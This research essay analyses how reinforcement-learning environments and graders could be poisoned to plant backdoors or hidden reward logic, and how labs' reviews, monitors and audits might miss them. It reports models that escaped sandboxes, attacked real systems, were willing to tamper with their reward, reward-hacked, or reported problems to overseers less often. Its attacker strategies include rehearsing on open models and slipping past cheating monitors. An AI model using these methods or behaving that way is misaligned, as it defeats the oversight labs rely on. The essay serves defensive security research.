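The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also moves the model towards the wrong answers that pass. It can also be negative, which pushes the model away from them. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so training pushes harder towards these wrong answers when they are already more common. This term does little to help an attacker whose chosen behaviour starts out very rare.

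*Backdoors in RLVR* describes an attack that exploits a rare existing behaviour. Models that normally refuse harmful requests will occasionally comply if asked often enough, and the poisoned tasks reward them when they do. The researchers kept only tasks on which a stand-in model had both given a harmful answer and solved the ordinary problem. Without this selection, attack success on one benchmark fell from 59.0 to 9.3 per cent.

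The author of an environment also writes the prompt and files that the model sees, and can use them to make a behaviour more common. The poisoned prompts in *Backdoors in RLVR* included examples that steered the model towards the kind of answer the attacker wanted. But the paper lists as a limitation that the attack needs lengthy instructions, which are easier to detect than the short triggers used in other kinds of training. An attacker who wants the model to do something unusual must either wait for it to happen by chance or ask for it in text that a reviewer can read.

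### When other training dilutes the effect

The experiments only partly support the idea that, when a lab trains a model on many environments, the clean ones will outweigh the effect of a poisoned one.

In *Malice in Agentland*, 40 poisoned examples among about 4,000 had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1 per cent, and 100 produced 97 per cent. Dilution therefore worked very well below a threshold somewhere between 80 and 100 examples. But *Backdoors in RLVR* found that 200 poisoned tasks were enough to implant a backdoor at every dataset size tested, which suggests that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share. This makes sense if the lab adds clean tasks without removing poisoned ones, because the model still trains on each poisoned task just as often.

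Such a threshold would rule out many attackers. A contractor with ten tasks would fall far short of 200. At vendors' usual prices, 200 tasks would cost a lab $40,000 to $400,000, a large part of a typical contract. But a dishonest vendor could easily supply that many, and the maintainer of a shared grading library could affect that many with one change.

Training on clean tasks afterwards may not help either. *Malice in Agentland* trained an already poisoned model with GRPO on 200 clean tasks. After three passes, the model completed 45.3 per cent of its ordinary tasks, up from 35.4 per cent, but attack success fell only from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent.

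This follows from the advantage formula. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the model never showed the bad behaviour there and never got a negative advantage for it. Clean training is more likely to change a habit that shows up everywhere, such as the full stops, but only if another grader scores that habit lower. Graders that ignore punctuation put no steady pressure on it.

Two things can work against a planted behaviour even if nobody knows it is there. Standard GRPO penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which limits both wanted and unwanted changes. Ordinary rewards also discourage behaviour that interferes with the task. When *Malice in Agentland* tried to teach a model to visit the attacker's website mid-task, the attack succeeded only 69 per cent of the time and the model completed just 5 per cent of its tasks. A lab would be much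 more likely to notice that than a leak that left the task intact.

These results come from small models and narrow training sets. Each of the main runs in *Backdoors in RLVR* used 8,000 to 13,000 clean examples from one subject, either maths, science or programming. Nobody has shown publicly that 200 poisoned tasks would be enough to plant a backdoor in a frontier lab's run, which mixes many kinds of task and continues with further stages of training.

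### No view of the training run

The attackers in the software cases could see whether their changes worked. Jia Tan received the error reports about the xz backdoor and repaired it. The SolarWinds intruders first shipped harmless test code, and their finished backdoor contacted them from inside victims' networks. An attacker at an environment vendor would probably see very little after delivering the environment.

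Labs guard their training plans, so a vendor often won't know which model trains on its environment, with which algorithm or for how long. The effect of the full-stop bonus depends on these details. When all eight attempts pass, the bonus counts for 20 times as much in GRPO as in Dr. GRPO. If the lab caps rewards at 1, the bonus disappears. If it discards every group in which all attempts pass the tests, the model never learns from that group. A filter that discards only groups with identical rewards would keep it, because the bonus makes the rewards differ. The lab may also stop using the task halfway through, or never use it.

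The attacker also doesn't know how many poisoned examples it would take to change the lab's model. *Malice in Agentland* found, by training its model repeatedly, that 40 examples were too few and 100 were enough, but an attacker who delivers one environment gets only one try. Adding many more poisoned tasks to be safe would give reviewers more to find.

The attacker also cannot control what else the model learns. GRPO gives every word of an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces anything that happens to accompany the marker. If the model tends to write full stops in longer comments, for example, it may learn to write longer comments. Labs also get unintended behavior when they train on their own rewards. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that a bias in GRPO can make incorrect answers progressively longer.

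Learned behaviour can also spread further than the attacker planned. In one comparison in *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attack succeeded 82 per cent of the time on kinds of harmful request not included in the poisoning, against 39 per cent for a backdoor taught by imitation. This would suit an attacker who wants as much harm as possible, but not one who wants a narrow, unnoticed effect, because a wider effect gives the lab more chances to notice it.

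An attacker who knows which lab used the environment can examine the model, but only after its release, and what they find would be hard to interpret. The model might end its comments with full stops for many reasons other than the changed reward. If it didn't, the attacker couldn't tell whether the lab had dropped the task, limited the reward or trained the habit away later.

Some attackers can see more of the training than others. A lab insider can look up the training settings and watch the scores during the run. A supplied opponent like the one in *Fox in the Henhouse* can react to the model's moves as they happen, so the planted program gets feedback even if its author learns nothing. A simulated customer could likewise react to the model within a single attempt. A vendor would not learn from either program how the lab weighted the environment or what training came later.

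### Rehearsing on open models

An attacker may not need feedback from the lab, because anyone can download an open model, train it on the poisoned environment and measure the result. There is some evidence for this. *Backdoors in RLVR* chose its poisoned tasks using only Llama 3 models, and the same method then worked on Qwen and Mistral models, which other companies had developed. Success dropped sharply without the selection step, which suggests that this preparation contributed a great deal.

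Larger models don't seem safer in the sizes researchers have tested. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, the attack in *Malice in Agentland* succeeded 47 per cent of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7 per cent on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The attacker in that study needed to know only the format in which the environment presents information and accepts actions, not the details of the victim's training run. A vendor knows that format because it builds the environment.

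However, an open model stands in for the lab's model but not for the rest of the lab's training. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the researchers chose the data mix and settings and ran the final training themselves. An attacker can learn from a rehearsal that a behaviour occurs often enough to reward and that GRPO can make it common. The attacker still won't know how many other environments the lab will use, whether it will limit the rewards, or what safety training will follow.

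Before training, the lab's model may also show the target behaviour at a different rate from the attacker's test model. Suppose the attacker tests on an open model that complies with a harmful request once in 50 attempts, while the lab's model complies once in 50,000. A group of eight attempts then has about a 15 per cent chance of containing the behaviour on the open model and a 0.016 per cent chance on the lab's. The poisoned task would look effective in the attacker's tests but teach the lab's model almost nothing. This matters more for behaviour that labs have trained their models to avoid than for a harmless habit like the full stops, which most models probably show often.

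Rehearsal would be most reliable against a company that trains an open model with a published method, because the attacker could copy both. An attacker targeting a lab with a private model could try to make the rehearsal more like the lab's training by stealing information. But a vendor's internal messages, like those that Lapsus$ claimed to have taken from Mercor, would be unlikely to contain the lab's training settings, because the lab has no need to share them with the vendor.

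## How closely labs check the environments they run

An attacker who has rehearsed a poisoned task on an open model still has to get it past the lab that buys it. Labs buy many graders, but at least one lab checks the environments it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated review of every environment before and during training runs. The review is meant to find tasks that are broken or easy to cheat at, and it has missed some. Anthropic does not describe any check for graders that somebody altered on purpose.

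### What buyers complain about

Labs have a financial reason to care about quality. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment startup, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, so a bad task usually wastes more money in training than the lab paid for it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that there was a "large amount of useless bad environments" on the market, and complained about buggy website replicas that vendors had produced quickly with AI. A founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while growing, because finding experts is easier than checking their work.

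The most detailed complaints come from Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, she describes throwing away vendors' environments because they taught models the wrong things. In one of her examples, a simulated sales database returns data that is several minutes old, so the model loses reward for sensible decisions. In another, a customer-support task rewards the model for marking a ticket as resolved, whether or not the customer's problem is solved. Some environments also fail to reset fully, so one attempt affects the score of the next.

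She finds these faults by reading attempts and deciding whether the model or the environment caused each failure. If the environment causes more than 5 per cent of failures, she advises fixing it before blaming the model, though her wording could also mean 5 per cent of all attempts. Either way, an experienced buyer expects some faults and wouldn't treat each one as a possible attack.

Vendors advertise accordingly. *RL Environments are Worthless*, a marketing piece by the vendor Chakra Labs, describes good tasks as difficult, realistic, reliably verifiable and hard to game. A task could meet all four standards and still give a small extra reward for something the lab never asked for.

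### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat. With that model, it began building tools to monitor what models learn in reinforcement learning. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated system that reviews all environments. When the system flags an environment, a person decides whether the problem is real.

By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the software around them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. These environments were already in use, so earlier checks had either missed the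 faults or not led to their removal.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A reviewer who sees many harmless warnings has good reason to doubt the next one, and an attacker trying to sabotage an environment would benefit from that doubt without having to create it.

Anthropic also froze the environments because it had found a fault in what graders could see. In a fraction of runs, it had accidentally trained on its models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments.

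OpenAI and Anthropic both trained several models with graders that read material they were not supposed to read. According to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, some graders for recent OpenAI models had access to the chains of thought of the models in training. Redwood names Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as the affected Anthropic models. Anthropic's fault lay in the software surrounding the tasks, so someone who opened only the task files might not have noticed it.

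Anthropic trained one of its large Opus-class models on 80 real environments with accidental flaws to see how they would affect it. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier training runs, and quality reviewers had found that others could be exploited. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The model misbehaved less before this training. Because Anthropic selected the environments for their flaws, the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few flawed ones would do in a normal mix. It does show that the kinds of flaws that had reached real training runs can seriously change a large model, whereas the poisoning experiments on language models used much smaller ones.

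Anthropic's figures are limited as evidence about vendors because the company does not say how many of the flagged environments it had bought. It also had an interest in presenting the freeze as a success, although it disclosed several failures that outsiders could not have discovered.

### OpenAI's rules and the Chinese labs

OpenAI has published more about what labs should do than about what its own reviewers have found. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of their models' misbehaviour last summer. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treated a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power,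 as a goal to work towards.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, to avoid rewarding cheating, OpenAI recommends cleaning training datasets with AI agents as well as by manual review and quality checks, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit the environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. Such a review evaluates the model and the safeguards around it, so it might miss a grader that slightly favours one style of comment.

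Chinese labs may check environments less closely. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, write that domestic vendors sell Chinese labs unreliable environments, and that employees told them the labs don't assign enough people to the problem. Project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and many people at the labs consider delays too damaging. They estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun are raising money to audit these environments themselves, so they have a reason to describe the gap as large.

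### Mistakes and malice call for different checks

A quality check can catch sabotage it wasn't designed to find. Suppose somebody edits the grader for the date library so that it accepts a repair that works only for 2024. A model in training will probably find this shortcut, and a monitor for reward hacking may flag it whether or not the edit was deliberate.

The same monitor would probably miss the bonus for comments that end with a full stop. A model earns the bonus only if it repairs the library, so the task still works and the model hasn't cheated.

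The response to a discovery also depends on what the reviewer is looking for. A quality reviewer can correct a wrong entry in an answer table without asking, as an investigator would, who made the change, whether that person's other tasks contain similar ones, and which training runs used them. During its freeze, Anthropic asked environment owners to test and fix their environments. This makes sense for quality, since the owner knows the environment best, but a dishonest owner would be investigating their own work. Anthropic's separate review of repaired environments provides some protection.

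Language models can read far more graders than people can, but it isn't clear that they recognise a planted change. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a judging model failed to filter poisoned examples out of training data, even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce. Grading code may be easier to check than training examples because a reviewer can run it.

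### Faults in public benchmarks

Outsiders can rarely inspect commercial environments, but they can inspect benchmarks, the public test sets that developers use to compare models. Coding benchmarks have much the same parts as a training environment: a repository, a prompt and tests that determine whether an attempt passes.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from GitHub. OpenAI released it in 2024 after paying software developers to screen the problems for faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of these (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions, which means at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark is faulty. Another OpenAI audit found flaws in about 30 per cent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. In June 2026 Epoch AI revised FrontierMath, a collection of very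 difficult maths problems, and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

Skilled people had prepared all three collections, and many researchers relied on them. The audits therefore show that faulty graders can persist for a long time despite expert attention, though they are not evidence that anyone introduced a fault deliberately.

OpenAI's audit for SWE-bench Verified started from problems that models often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it is less likely to find tests that accept wrong work, because those make models succeed more often. Planted reward logic would probably also raise the success rate, because its author wants the model to earn reward. An auditor looking for it would also need to examine problems that models pass.

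Purchased environments may have fewer errors than benchmarks. A lab can return a bad task to the vendor or stop using it, while researchers keep using the same benchmark for years so that scores stay comparable. Training also produces many attempts at each task, which the lab can search for cheating. But fewer outsiders read commercial tasks, and vendors often work under pressure to deliver quickly. We therefore can't infer the error rate in purchased environments from the errors in benchmarks.

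Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also develops AI models, has published some of the environments for its MiMo v2.6 models, which gives a more direct view. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of these environments had leaks in their Git logs, which record changes to a repository. In the leap-year example, a model could use such a leak to look up the official repair. Such leaks are one of the best-known faults in coding tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees had warned about them. CMLKevin and Sun do not say whether Xiaomi built the environments or bought them, or whether it removed the leaks before training.

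### One supplier's mistake at several labs

In 2026 several labs failed to notice the same fault in tests built by an outside company. An SC Media commentary on contracts for AI testing identifies the company as Irregular, which evaluates how well models can hack. Irregular said the incidents its customers disclosed all came from the same issue in one evaluation scenario. It fixed the problem and notified the people affected.

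The scenario was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't. In OpenAI's case, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which the model attacked. Ofonagoro's report on the shared testing vendor also lists an incident at Meta.

Anthropic has published its own detailed assessment of four incidents during evaluations that a single partner had built. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and the models broke into real systems while trying to solve the exercises. The earliest known incident happened in January 2026 with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic started looking for such incidents only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a sandbox during a different evaluation.

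Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. In August, staff found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

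Irregular's mistake was accidental and affected evaluation rather than training. It may make labs look less careful about training than they are. Anthropic says that its security work in the spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", and that it generally reviewed only a sample of their transcripts afterwards. By contrast, it was already reviewing all its training environments automatically.

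Still, this kind of fault should be easier to find than an altered grader. A model that reaches the internet leaves public addresses in its transcript, which Anthropic searched for, while an altered grader returns an ordinary-looking score. The labs had also trusted a supplier's description of its own environment without checking it thoroughly enough. Anthropic acknowledges that it had "largely" relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

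### When reviewers face deliberate faults

Accidental faults can't show how well reviewers detect deliberate deception. The best-known experiment on this took place in 2020, when Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to send a handful of small patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each faulty patch appeared to fix a minor problem but would have introduced a more serious one. They called these "hypocrite commits" and described the experiment in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021).

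They argued that such patches can get past reviewers because the harmful part is small and depends on code elsewhere in the kernel. They said they told the maintainers about each fault before anyone could merge the patch, and supplied a correct one instead.

Many kernel developers were furious that the researchers had deceived them and used their time, much of it unpaid, without permission. Wu and Lu replied that they were studying the review process, not the people in it, and the university's ethics board had decided the project was not research on human subjects. In April 2021, after another Minnesota researcher sent patches that looked suspicious, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, stopped accepting contributions from the university and began to remove earlier ones. Developers then had to recheck many patches, most of them submitted in good faith. Wu and Lu apologised and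 withdrew the paper.

The two sides also disagreed about the result. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed the episode and concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored all the faulty patches. Whichever account is right, a handful of patches is too few to measure how often reviewers miss a deliberate fault. The study supports the weaker claim that a harmful change can look like a useful repair, and that a reviewer needs to understand the surrounding code to tell the difference.

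Reviewers of environments might do better or worse than the kernel's maintainers. A short grader is much simpler than the kernel, with less surrounding code to understand. But the maintainers read patches individually and know that a mistake could affect millions of machines, whereas a vendor's reviewer may have hundreds of tasks to approve. A lab could test its own reviewers by planting harmless faults in their queue, and could avoid the ethical problem by getting their consent in advance.

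### How many tasks a lab would have to read

Suppose a lab can't read every task and checks a random sample. If a share *p* of the tasks contains a planted change, a reader recognises a change with probability *r*, and the sample contains *n* tasks, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p* × *r*)ⁿ

The formula treats each task as an independent draw, which is close enough when the sample is a small part of the total. The table gives the results for a 2 per cent share and for a contractor who altered ten of the 2,500 tasks in a contract.

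| Share of tasks altered | Changes a reader recognises | Tasks read | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 150 | 95% |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | 150 | 26% |
| 2% | 1 in 10 | 1,500 | 95% |
| 0.4% (10 in 2,500) | All | 150 | 45% |
| 0.4% (10 in 2,500) | 1 in 10 | 150 | 6% |

If an attacker has tampered with 2 per cent of the tasks, a reader who recognises every change has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by reading 150 tasks. At half an hour per task, that takes 75 hours, which a lab could easily spare. A reader who recognises only one change in ten would need to read about 1,500 tasks to have the same chance, which would take almost 19 weeks of full-time work.

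The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a measurement for graders. It also has to account for how colleagues respond when a reader raises a warning. If a reader notices one change in five and a colleague dismisses half of the warnings as false alarms, the effective rate is one in ten. Labs could therefore catch more changes by handling warnings better, even if readers noticed no more than they do now.

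Larger samples help less against the contractor. Even if the lab read all 2,500 tasks, a reader with a 10 per cent chance of recognising each change would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. But *Backdoors in RLVR* used 200 tasks, far more than ten, so the changes that are hardest to find by reading may also be the least likely to affect the model.

The attacker's tasks also make up a smaller share of the collection when a lab combines several suppliers' work. Two hundred altered tasks are 2 per cent of 10,000 but 0.2 per cent of 100,000. A reviewer who recognises every altered task they read, and who samples 150 tasks from the larger collection, has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the number of altered tasks matters more than their share, as *Backdoors in RLVR* suggests, the larger collection makes the attack harder to find without making it much weaker.

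Reading 150 task folders won't reveal altered code in a shared grading library unless somebody also opens the library. That one change affects every task, so a reader who recognises every change needs to read only the library. A reader who recognises one change in ten has a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and reading more tasks that use the same library doesn't raise that chance. Having 22 readers would raise it to 90 per cent if their mistakes were independent, but people with similar training tend to miss the same things.

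These figures also assume that the lab chooses tasks at random. If it concentrates on new authors or on tasks that models often fail, an attacker with a good record and working tasks will face less scrutiny than the table suggests. But a lab can also find a change without reading code, by running attempts whose correct scores it already knows. If the change is in a library, the lab might find the problem in any task that uses that library.

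### Whether the attacker has to be an insider

Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning post-training data requires insider access. Post-training follows a model's initial training on a very large collection of text, and includes most reinforcement learning. They reason that labs get most post-training data from private sources, so an outsider can't put poisoned material on the internet and wait for a lab to collect it. They allow some exceptions, such as users who deliberately give misleading feedback on a model's answers.

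This claim is too narrow if "insider" means an employee of the lab, as it does in Banerjee and Aarne's list of possible attackers. A contractor who writes tasks for a vendor can put material into post-training without a job at the lab or a login to its systems, and so can an intruder at the vendor. Banerjee and Aarne's broader account allows for this route, since it includes supply-chain compromise among the ways a state might get access.

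Banerjee and Aarne's distinction is still useful, because a contractor has only some of an employee's advantages. They expect insiders to succeed more often because insiders can study the lab's filters and design data to pass them. A contractor can write a grader but normally can't see which automated checks the lab will run on it, which warnings the lab's reviewers tend to dismiss, or how much of the delivery anyone will read. The contractor may learn something when the vendor returns a rejected task, though the vendor may not pass on the lab's reasons.

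Banerjee and Aarne also think labs probably vet post-training data less rigorously than text collected from the internet, because they know that outsiders poison public data and may underestimate insiders. Anthropic's review of all its environments is evidence against the simplest version of this claim, that nobody checks the data. But the review was designed to find accidental faults, and vendors' staff have legitimate reasons to send code to the lab. If a lab trusted them like its own staff, without having hired or vetted them, it would give outsiders much of an insider's access.

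## How the software compromises were found and undone, and whether planted reward logic would be

People can still notice the effects of a malicious change after it has got past every reviewer. In the xz, SolarWinds and LiteLLM compromises, somebody investigated something odd on a running system and read the malicious code only afterwards. The effects of planted reward logic would be harder to notice, and deleting the logic would not undo them.

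### Three odd symptoms

Finding the xz backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences", Andres Freund wrote on LWN in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024). In March 2024 he was timing small pieces of code and wanted his computer as idle as possible so that other programs wouldn't disturb the measurements. He noticed that sshd, the remote-login server, was using a surprising amount of processor time, even though the login attempts were failing at once because of wrong usernames. A profiler, which shows where a program spends its time, traced the work to xz's library but couldn't identify the function responsible. Freund then remembered an odd Valgrind error from his automated database tests a few weeks earlier.

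Freund measured the login delay only after he had become suspicious, although people often say that the delay exposed the backdoor. A failed login took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299, mostly because the backdoor was searching through tables of function names in memory. The attacker had tried to hide this delay. The backdoor checked for signs that somebody was running sshd from a terminal or a debugging tool, so the slowdown disappeared when Freund first started sshd by hand. He first suspected that somebody had tampered with Debian's package, and only later found that the project's own releases contained the backdoor.

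Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that FireEye's investigation began in late November 2020, when an alert showed an employee's account registering a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye's staff checked this one and learned that the employee had not registered any phone. Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* quotes him as saying that, apart from the extra phone, somebody was "accessing our network just like we do".

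FireEye noticed the intruders only when the intruders registered a phone. By then, SolarWinds' customers had been running the backdoor for months. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case. After ruling out almost every other explanation for how the intruders got in, they examined one of the company's SolarWinds servers. They then decompiled the whole Orion platform and found the backdoor.

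The LiteLLM malware crashed a laptop that belonged to Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). The malicious file in version 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started and then started Python again, so each copy launched another. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the laptop was running about 11,000 processes when McMahon forced it to shut down at 11:09 UTC. He identified the malware at 11:40 with the help of an AI coding assistant.

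FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) points out that the endless copying was a bug in the malware. Version 1.82.7, released 13 minutes before 1.82.8, didn't contain the faulty file, and FutureSearch added a warning about it only at 12:30, after publishing its report on 1.82.8. If the attackers had released only 1.82.7, McMahon's laptop would probably have kept working.

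| Attack | First sign | Cause of the sign | Release to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | sshd used too much processor time | The backdoor's own work | 34 days |
| SolarWinds | A second phone on an employee's account | The intruders' later activity | Nearly nine months |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 | Thousands of Python processes | A bug in the malware | 48 minutes |

Code review exposed none of the three attacks, but reading the code confirmed each one once somebody knew where to look. The three cases make review look weaker than it is, because they became famous after getting past it. PyPI works with security researchers who regularly scan packages and report malware, most of which arrives in new packages that few people have installed. But the three cases may also leave out attacks with no noticeable symptom, which might still be undiscovered.

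### What a changed reward would leave behind

Planted reward logic doesn't need to open a network connection, steal a password or crash anything. A grader is supposed to read an attempt and return a number, and a grader with the full-stop bonus still does that with almost no extra computation, so an engineer watching processor use or network traffic would see nothing unusual. The traces would be in the scores, the model's attempts and the trained model's behaviour, and different people look at each of these.

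The engineers who run the training see the scores. They mainly want to know whether the model is improving and which tasks are too easy or too hard, so they have little reason to compare the rewards of two correct repairs. If they have time for extra checks, they will probably look for cheating. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested how to allocate a limited number of such checks in GRPO training. It started from small models that already cheated in about a quarter of their attempts, and applied a stronger check to some of the attempts that had passed a weak one.

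The best results came from first checking groups in which few attempts had passed. This fits the advantage formula, because a single pass among many failures gets a very large advantage. On programming tasks, this order almost eliminated cheating within about ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers checked groups in random order, between 36 and 52 per cent of attempts late in training were still cheating. The researchers also had to score the caught attempts below ordinary failures, because only taking away the undeserved reward made the method no better than checking groups at random.

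A lab that followed the same priority would look in the wrong place for the full-stop bonus, which has the most influence in groups where every attempt passes. The stronger check would also find nothing wrong with the repairs that earned the bonus.

Other staff, or models working for them, read the attempts themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that this takes human experts or judging models, which can also fail. It instead builds known weaknesses into an environment, so that software can record exactly when a model exploits one. This reliably measures how often a model cheats, but it can't reveal a weakness that somebody else has added.

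Reading a model's attempts can still reveal many faults. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 environments. The company used the model's attempts to audit the environments before and throughout the run, and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The faults included leaked reference answers and solutions that the model could recover from the environment, which would let it pass without doing the work.

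An auditor who notices a new habit in a model also has to work out what caused it. Avalon-M1 works as a team of agents that share one reward for the result. During training, the proportion of attempts in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 per cent. An auditor who saw only this rise might suspect that the reward included a bonus for reviewing, but the agents may have reviewed more because it led to better results.

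Avalon-M1 also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training didn't reward such reports, but their experiments don't isolate the cause, even though they had built the training system and could examine all of it. An outside evaluator who saw the same decline would be much less likely to trace it to one grader among thousands.

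### What audits of trained models have found

The last people who might notice something are the safety evaluators who test a model after training. The experiment closest to their task studied secret loyalties, in which a model covertly serves the interests of a particular person or organisation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to take harmful action. Otherwise it was supposed to behave normally.

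Lamerton and Roger used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, without a grader or reward. Their results show how hard such behaviour is to find, but they don't show whether an altered grader could produce it.

All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations in which the user's views didn't meet the conditions, and in at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

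The auditors then looked for the loyalty with black-box methods, which use a model's responses but not its internal workings. They tried five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the beginning of its answer for it. None detected anything when the auditors knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or also knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique worked in 17 per cent of attempts on one model. Without the name, Petri, an automated auditing agent, also couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones.

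Lamerton and Roger also diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, while keeping the model's total exposure to poisoned examples roughly constant. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read 100 random conversations from each training set and rated how concerning they were, from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of training data | Loyalty appears when conditions are met | Best simple audit, politician known | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
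|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. The numbers are tiny, though, and they measure how many alarms were correct, not how many poisoned conversations the monitor missed. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones at the three shares, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

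This kind of monitoring would be harder in reinforcement learning. The poisoned conversations contained the harmful behaviour in full, whereas an environment contains a task and a grader, and the model writes the attempts during training. A monitor might still recognise the poisoned tasks from *Backdoors in RLVR*, which include harmful requests in plain text, but it would have no reason to flag code comments that end with a full stop.

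The black-box audits may also have failed partly because the loyalty was narrow. Even when Petri was given both the politician and the conditions, the loyalty rarely or never appeared in its conversations with the models trained on diluted data. The samples were also small, with 30 responses for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. Finding nothing in 30 responses is compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10 per cent.

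Labs can examine their own models' internal activity, which outside evaluators usually can't. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier experiments in which researchers analysed this activity to recover hidden objectives, and others in which simple measurements of it detected backdoors. Lamerton and Roger did not test such methods on their own models.

A lab can also test versions saved partway through training, which may reveal a fault that is easy to miss in the finished model. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger taught the 7-billion-parameter model a simple backdoor, a fixed response to a fixed phrase. After about 1,000 examples, the model also gave this response to 21 per cent of inputs without the phrase. By 16,000 examples, that had fallen to 1 per cent.

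Freund and FireEye noticed a symptom first and then found the code, but investigators of a model might have to work in the opposite order. A lab that first finds an altered grader knows which behaviour to test for, and the secret-loyalty audits worked better when the auditors had this kind of knowledge. Without it, auditors would have to test every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per pair, that would be 200,000 conversations.

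Even an auditor who knows what to look for needs a baseline model for comparison. When Petri ran its conversations with full knowledge, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking responses 40 per cent of the time, but the untrained version gave them 70 per cent of the time. A lab's best baseline would be its own model from just before the suspect environment entered training.

### Why a planted flaw can pass for a mistake

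McMahon's assistant at first mistook the LiteLLM malware for something harmless. It told him that the encoded commands filling his screen were a normal way for programming tools to run Python, and blamed a runaway process. This was a sensible guess, because such commands are common and very few people are the first to discover an attack. McMahon kept asking, and the innocent explanation no longer held once the assistant found the file, because code that collects passwords and sends them to an imitation of LiteLLM's website has no legitimate purpose.

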